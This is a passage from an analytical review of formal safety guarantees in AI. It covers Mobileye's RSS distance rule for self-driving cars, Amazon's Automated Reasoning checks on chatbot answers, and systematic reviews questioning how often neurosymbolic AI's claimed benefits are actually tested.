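or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a while it responds and must then brake by at least b_min. The front car may brake by at most b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

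Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.4 metres

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or drive backwards.

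The result depends heavily on the chosen values:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Suppose the RSS rule assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but it brakes at 10. If the rear car is 40.4 metres behind, reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule permits, it hits the front car at about 23 km/h without having broken the rule. Assuming the hardest possible braking would prevent this, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that the required gaps would stop traffic from flowing normally. Mobileye says the values can be adjusted to the country and the situation, so two cars could both comply with RSS and keep quite different distances.

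The RSS guarantee is also limited to accidents that the car causes, under a formal definition of who is responsible. It doesn't cover every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent one of them from swerving into it.

Perception is a separate problem. In the example above, the software would treat a 35-metre gap as safe if the car's network estimated it at 45 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing, in which at least two independent systems can detect any object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one fatality per billion hours. If two systems each independently missed a danger in one hour out of 30,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But heavy rain could blind both at once, which would make the true rate of joint failure much higher.

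### Evidence for the distance rule

Most of the published support for RSS concerns the rules themselves. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues propose setting the rules' parameters from recordings of ordinary human driving. This can make the assumptions more realistic, but human drivers also crash, so matching their behaviour doesn't establish that a distance is safe.

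Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the RSS rules to situations that lead to crashes, as classified by the US road safety agency. This can show whether the rules address common types of crash, but not how often cars that follow them crash on real roads.

A direct test of the rule would compare crash rates for the same cars with and without it, but no such comparison seems to be public. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers would not isolate the rule's effect, because the two also differ in sensors, maps, routes and much else.

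Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that road data cannot establish that a self-driving car is safe. They put the rate for human drivers at about one fatality per million hours of driving. A car with that rate has a 37% chance of completing a million hours without a fatality, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety. They estimate that verifying a target of one fatality per billion hours would require a fleet to drive 30 billion miles, and to start again after every software change. They also reject simulation as a full substitute, because a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may not be accurate for another.

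Their argument is strong for deaths but weaker for minor collisions and emergency braking, which are far more common. A company could measure whether RSS reduces them and whether it causes needless braking without driving billions of miles.

### From a company's policy to a verdict

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a written policy. It is the only one of the three cases whose main paper describes a product already on sale. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reported "soundness" above 99%. An, Bayless and colleagues, in another version of the paper with the same title, describe the service in detail. It works in four steps:

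1. A language model translates the policy document into variables and logical rules. Experts can then inspect, test and correct them.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the conversation into premises ("the customer is a senior") and a claim ("the customer can't enter").
3. A logic solver checks whether the three translations have the same meaning. By default, the service approves nothing if they disagree.
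4. The solver compares the claim with the premises and rules. The claim is "valid" if it must be true, "invalid" if it must be false and "satisfiable" if it could be either. If the premises themselves contradict the rules, the verdict is "impossible".

An and colleagues give the example of a park that normally charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season. The discounted price is $22.50, which comes to $32.50 with the fee and $35.75 after tax, so the chatbot answers no.

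But the policy also lets visitors buy credits for $0.60 each and use each one as a dollar toward up to half the price. The senior discount then falls to 25%, which makes the price $38.125 before tax. The visitor can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. The visitor can therefore afford to enter, and the service correctly refuses to approve the chatbot's answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models that An and colleagues tested, had accepted it.

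That verdict depends on how one reads "the final expense", the amount the policy says is taxed. The service calculates the tax on what the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full price of $38.125 instead, the total would be $35.94, and the chatbot's answer would be right. The solver's arithmetic is exact under either reading, but a person has to decide which one the park intended.

### How many valid answers go unapproved

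An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about 59 documents, using rules that no expert had corrected. They ran each case three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, of which 1,131 concerned valid answers. The table compares the service with other methods:

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Valid answers not approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
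| Amazon's service, three translations | 169 | 10 | 962 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 814 | 7.8% |
| Language-model judge, three votes | 366 | 30 | 765 | 7.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT, a consistency check | 976 | 118 | 155 | 10.8% |
| LINC, another logic-based system | 75 | 1 | 1,056 | 1.3% |

The service's soundness was 99.4%. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. About one in 18 of the answers the service approved was wrong, and it failed to approve 85% of the valid answers.

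The service made a third as many wrong approvals as the language-model judge, mainly because it approved fewer than half as many answers. If the judge had approved only 179 answers at the same error rate, about 14 would have been wrong, compared with the service's 10. On this test, the formal rules therefore had only a small advantage over a more cautious judge. LINC had a much lower error rate, but it couldn't translate 41% of the cases into logic.

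An and colleagues accept the low approval rate because in regulated industries a wrong approval can do more harm than a delay. A company can send unapproved answers to its staff or have the chatbot revise them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same service checked the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show that customers received more correct ones. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds.

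Correcting the rules by hand seems to help. An and colleagues tested Ryanair's refund policy on 62 items. After correction, the share of valid answers the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. One fault was a general rule that passengers who didn't travel get no refund, which contradicted an exception for passengers denied boarding. The corrections took several hours. Only about a third of the test items were new to the people making the corrections, so the improvement might be smaller on other questions.

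All but one of the paper's 30 authors work for Amazon Web Services, and their version of the test data is not public. They made most of the faulty answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition from a correct answer, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

The encoded rules cover only the policy. The service cannot check whether a customer who claims to be a senior is one, or whether the policy is lawful. An and colleagues mention users in education, finance and logistics, but they give no figures for wrong refunds, complaints or other losses with and without the service.

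### Measuring the effect in use

Chiatti and colleagues call balancing formal assurances against their limits in complex real-world deployments a core open challenge. That balance is much harder to measure in some of the three cases than in others.

A randomized test would be easiest to run on chatbots. A company could switch the checks on for a random half of its conversations and have reviewers audit the answers without knowing which half they came from. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful without the checks and 1% with them. Auditing about 2,300 conversations in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Amazon's customers run chatbots with thousands of interactions a day, so the main expense would be the reviewers' time. The company would also have to count delays and cases passed to staff, since the service leaves so many valid answers unapproved.

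A safeguard's effect is harder to measure in cars and aircraft because serious accidents are rare and removing the safeguard for a study would be unethical. A car company could run Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in the background, without letting it control the car, and record each time it would have braked. Reviewers could then judge how often braking would have prevented a collision and how often it would have been unnecessary. They would still have to estimate how other drivers would have reacted to the braking.

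## Reviews of how often the literature tests the claims

Measured effects are scarce in the research literature, as they are in deployed systems. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were many claims about the trustworthiness of neurosymbolic systems, but that no one had fully tested those claims across several measures. Belle and Marcus (2026) nonetheless advocate these approaches in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, calling them the most promising path for applications that need explainability and trustworthiness. Marra and colleagues more cautiously present several benefits, such as learning from less data, as hypotheses that still need testing.

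Several systematic reviews cover neurosymbolic systems in general, including some without symbolic constraints, so they are only indirect evidence about constraints.

### Which benefits the papers claim

Sarker, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, looked for neurosymbolic papers at five leading AI conferences from 2011 to 2020, reading the abstracts and sometimes the introductions. They found 43, of which 40 dated from 2017 or later, and recorded which of four benefits each design offered:

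| Benefit | Papers (of 43) |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 |
| Handling inputs unlike the training data | 8 |
| Learning from small datasets | 7 |
| Recovering from errors | 2 |

The lack of work on recovering from errors matters for safety because the harm a system does often depends on what happens after its first mistake. But the table counts claims rather than test results, because Sarker and colleagues "usually went with the authors' own positioning" when they classified a paper.

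In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker searched specifically for work on interpretability, safety, fairness and privacy. They searched more than 10,000 conference papers from 2021 and 2022 for titles with terms such as "logic", "rule" and "concept", then checked whether the matching papers often used words such as "safe" or "interpretable". They selected 54 papers in which trustworthiness was a central aim. Of these, 52 were about interpretability, one was about safety and one was about fairness.

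The safety count is probably too low. The list of title terms did not include "shield" or "constraint". A second search started from titles that suggested trustworthiness, but it kept only papers that repeatedly used "symbol" or a word derived from it. A paper on shielding can discuss automata and temporal logic at length without using any of those words. The count therefore suggests that researchers who describe their work as symbolic rarely aim at safety, but it doesn't show how many papers tested a formal safety rule.

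For *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, Colelough and Regli (2025) searched several databases for papers from 2020 to 2024 and kept only the 167, out of 1,428, that had public code. Of these, 63% dealt with learning and inference and 28% with explainability or trustworthiness. They concluded that significant gaps remained in explainability and trustworthiness.

Sarker and colleagues counted interpretability as a benefit in 58% of the papers they reviewed, but Colelough and Regli counted explainability and trustworthiness together as a research topic in only 28% of theirs. Some of this gap may come from the difference between the two samples. But it is consistent with an observation Michel--Delétie and Sarker made during their search, that many papers treat interpretability as a welcome by-product and hardly discuss it. None of the three reviews has a category for control.

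### Whether the papers met the promised goals

Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, asked whether systems that process language had achieved five goals that advocates had set for the field. Their search returned 21,462 papers from the previous three years. They narrowed these to 1,902 by restricting the publishers, then read the papers in increasing depth until 59 remained. For each one, they recorded which goals it had met "as reported by the authors":

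| Goal | Studies that reported meeting it (of 59) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34 |
| Interpretability | 20 |
| Handling inputs unlike the training data | 15 |
| Learning from less data | 15 |
| Transfer to a new subject area | 12 |

The studies met 96 of a possible 295 goals, or about a third. Twelve studies met none. Only one, of a system that learns rules for playing text-based games, met all five. Hamilton and colleagues answered the question in their title with "we are not there yet".

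They also compared four kinds of design:

| Design | How it works | Studies | Share of goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | A symbolic program is in charge and calls neural networks | 4 | 45% |
| Cooperative | A network and a symbolic reasoner exchange results, and the network learns from the reasoner's errors | 9 | 40% |
| Compiled | Developers build the rules into the network's structure or its training loss | 23 | 29.5% |
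| Sequential | A program turns symbolic knowledge into numbers and feeds them to an ordinary network | 23 | 21.6% |

Compiled designs matter most here because they include soft constraints. The review's abstract says these designs met the most goals, but its table contradicts this. The results for individual studies imply that compiled designs met about 37% of goals, which is higher than the table's figure but still lower than the share for nested and cooperative designs.

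The ranking is weak evidence. The four nested studies had 20 possible goals between them, so a single goal changes their share by five percentage points. Hamilton and colleagues say there were too few results for definite conclusions. They also found it hard to agree on which papers belonged in the review, with a kappa of only 0.33 when two of them first screened the papers independently.

Studies that applied rules or logic explicitly, during or after training, met 37.8% of their goals, compared with 29.4% for studies that absorbed the symbolic knowledge into the network's internal numbers. The review's scores came from the researchers' own reports, and researchers may be quicker to call a system interpretable when its rules are visible. It is therefore unclear whether explicit rules have a real advantage or are only described more generously.

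### Credit for having symbols

Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded explainability themselves instead of relying on the researchers' claims. They collected 191 studies spanning about ten years from Google Scholar and ResearchGate. For each design, they asked whether people can read the representation linking the network to the symbolic part and follow how the system reaches its decision.

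| Explainability | Studies (of 191) |
|---|---|
| Low | 74 |
| Medium-low | 110 |
| Medium | 3 |
| Medium-high | 1 |
| High | 3 |

Almost all of the studies (96%) received one of the two lowest grades. All three studies with the highest grade used logical neural networks, in which each neuron stands for part of a logical formula.

These grades are much harsher than the researchers' own claims, and reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on similar designs. Sarker and colleagues classed 25 papers as interpretable, including the one that introduced the semantic loss, although that method leaves no reasoning to inspect in the finished network. Zhang and Sheng considered several papers on loss functions, including one that used a semantic loss to recognise human activities, and concluded that these methods had not made the models more interpretable.

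Zhang and Sheng graded systems by reading their designs, which can't show whether users catch errors in practice. They gave the lowest grade to a system by Marconato and colleagues that identifies named concepts, such as colour and shape, and then applies explicit rules to them, because nobody can directly check the network that identifies the concepts. This caution is justified, given how often networks learn reasoning shortcuts, but a user might still catch an error by comparing the named colour with the image. The result shows that few systems are readable from start to finish. It doesn't show that 96% of them are useless to the people who inspect them.

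Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published the largest of these reviews, *Symbols and Neurons*, in July 2026. They searched four databases for papers from January 2017 to June 2025 and found about 50,000 records. Removing duplicates and papers from less prominent venues left 3,749, which a program sorted by topic before choosing 535 to represent them. The final review included 273 studies, some found with the help of experts. Stan and colleagues recorded how each study evaluated its system, so their review is the most direct evidence on how often researchers test their claims.

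Few of the studies reviewed had human participants, and evaluation methods varied widely. Only a minority of papers explicitly connected their explanations to policies or risk controls. The selection program was designed to favour papers that differed from others on the same topic, so the sample doesn't give exact proportions for the whole literature. Still, there is no obvious reason why this would have excluded studies with human participants in particular.

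Stan and colleagues also warn that "symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability". Interpretability depends on how many conditions a rule has, how deep a decision tree is, and how the system presents them. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 paths, each readable, but few people could keep the whole tree in mind. For high-stakes uses, they recommend tests with users or auditors. They also want researchers to report how often a system satisfies its constraints and how faithfully its explanations reflect what the network does.

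Some recent papers still infer benefits directly from the use of symbols. Scaraggi and colleagues write that an interface made of understandable symbols "naturally facilitates" interaction between people and AI, and that greater interpretability can increase users' trust. Trust is a poor substitute for a test of understanding, because even explanations of little use can make the public too willing to accept a system, as Michel--Delétie and Sarker point out.

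### Missing failures

All 59 studies in Hamilton and colleagues' review reported performance equal to or better than their benchmarks. These studies are unlikely to represent everything researchers tried. Even if 95% of all attempts had succeeded, the chance of 59 out of 59 succeeding would be only about 5%.

Publication bias is one likely reason, since journals and conferences prefer positive results and researchers may not write up methods that failed. Researchers can also adjust a method until it performs well on a benchmark, or choose a benchmark that suits it. Sarker and colleagues could not examine rejected papers. The conferences they covered often accepted at most 20% of submissions, so they estimated that researchers had submitted at least five neurosymbolic papers for every one published. Many of the rejected papers probably appeared elsewhere, and rejection doesn't mean that a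 method failed. But a review limited to leading conferences is likely to overstate how well the methods work.

Other researchers would also struggle to check the successes. More than 80% of the studies Hamilton and colleagues reviewed did not provide their code or details of the computers they used, and nearly every study had its own dataset.

Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, found similar problems in a survey organised by task. They searched a computer science bibliography for papers published at leading venues from 2017 to 2024, examined the 172 results, and excluded short papers, purely logical methods and uninterpretable methods. They complain that the field lacks a clear definition of "neurosymbolic", and that some papers use the term for systems with no structured symbolic component.

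Delvecchio and colleagues also found that researchers often test a new method on artificial tasks designed around its strengths. On WN18RR, a benchmark for finding missing links between words, different papers reported substantially different results for the same neural baselines. Whether a new method appears to improve on a baseline can therefore depend on which paper its designers cite. If one paper reports 45% for the baseline and another reports 49%, a new method that scores 47% beats only the first figure.

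When Delvecchio and colleagues compared seven neurosymbolic systems with purely neural competitors, the neurosymbolic systems lost five times:

| System | Task | Score | Difference from competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMLR | Finding relations in documents | 77.9% | +10.8 |
| QA-NatVer | Checking factual claims | 70.3% | −20.0 |
| NSLM | Checking posts with text and images | 84.4% | −3.7 |
| SLEER | Common sense about time | 69.0% | −10.5 |
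| LECTER | Common sense about time, in dialogues | 71.5% | +6.5 |
| NS-Dial | Writing replies in a dialogue | 10.6 | −9.4 |
| NS3D | Answering questions about 3D scenes | 67.0% | −10.5 |

(The scores for NS-Dial measure how closely its replies match reference replies. The others are accuracy or F1 scores.)

The contrast with Hamilton and colleagues' 59 successes shows how much the results depend on who chooses the competitor. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the symbols. QA-NatVer learned from a small training set, and NSLM's competitor used more advanced vision models. LECTER's win is also doubtful because its score and its competitor's came from different measures of accuracy. None of the seven comparisons measured safety, control or whether people understood the system. A hospital might accept a four-point loss in accuracy if doctors caught more errors, but we can't tell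 from the table whether they would.

### Baselines that age

LECTER was compared with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Hamilton and colleagues illustrated the weakness of language models with the even older GPT-3, which had suggested cutting a door in half with a table saw to get a wide table through the doorway. They took this as proof that GPT-3 had no common sense. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the example is now weak evidence that language models need symbolic help.

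Newer competitors explain only some of the losses in Delvecchio and colleagues' table. QA-NatVer and NS3D lost to systems published a year later, but SLEER lost to one published two years earlier.

Better neural models can also help neurosymbolic systems, because a network that recognizes images more accurately gives the rules more reliable facts. An old comparison can therefore underestimate a constrained system as well as overestimate it. To find out whether a constraint still helps, researchers have to test a current model with and without it, as Palumbo and colleagues did with FORGE, and repeat the test when newer models come out.

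A proof that a layer's output satisfies a rule still holds when a better network replaces the old one. But the guarantee is less valuable if the new network rarely breaks the rule without the constraint, and the delay and blocked actions that come with the constraint are then harder to justify.
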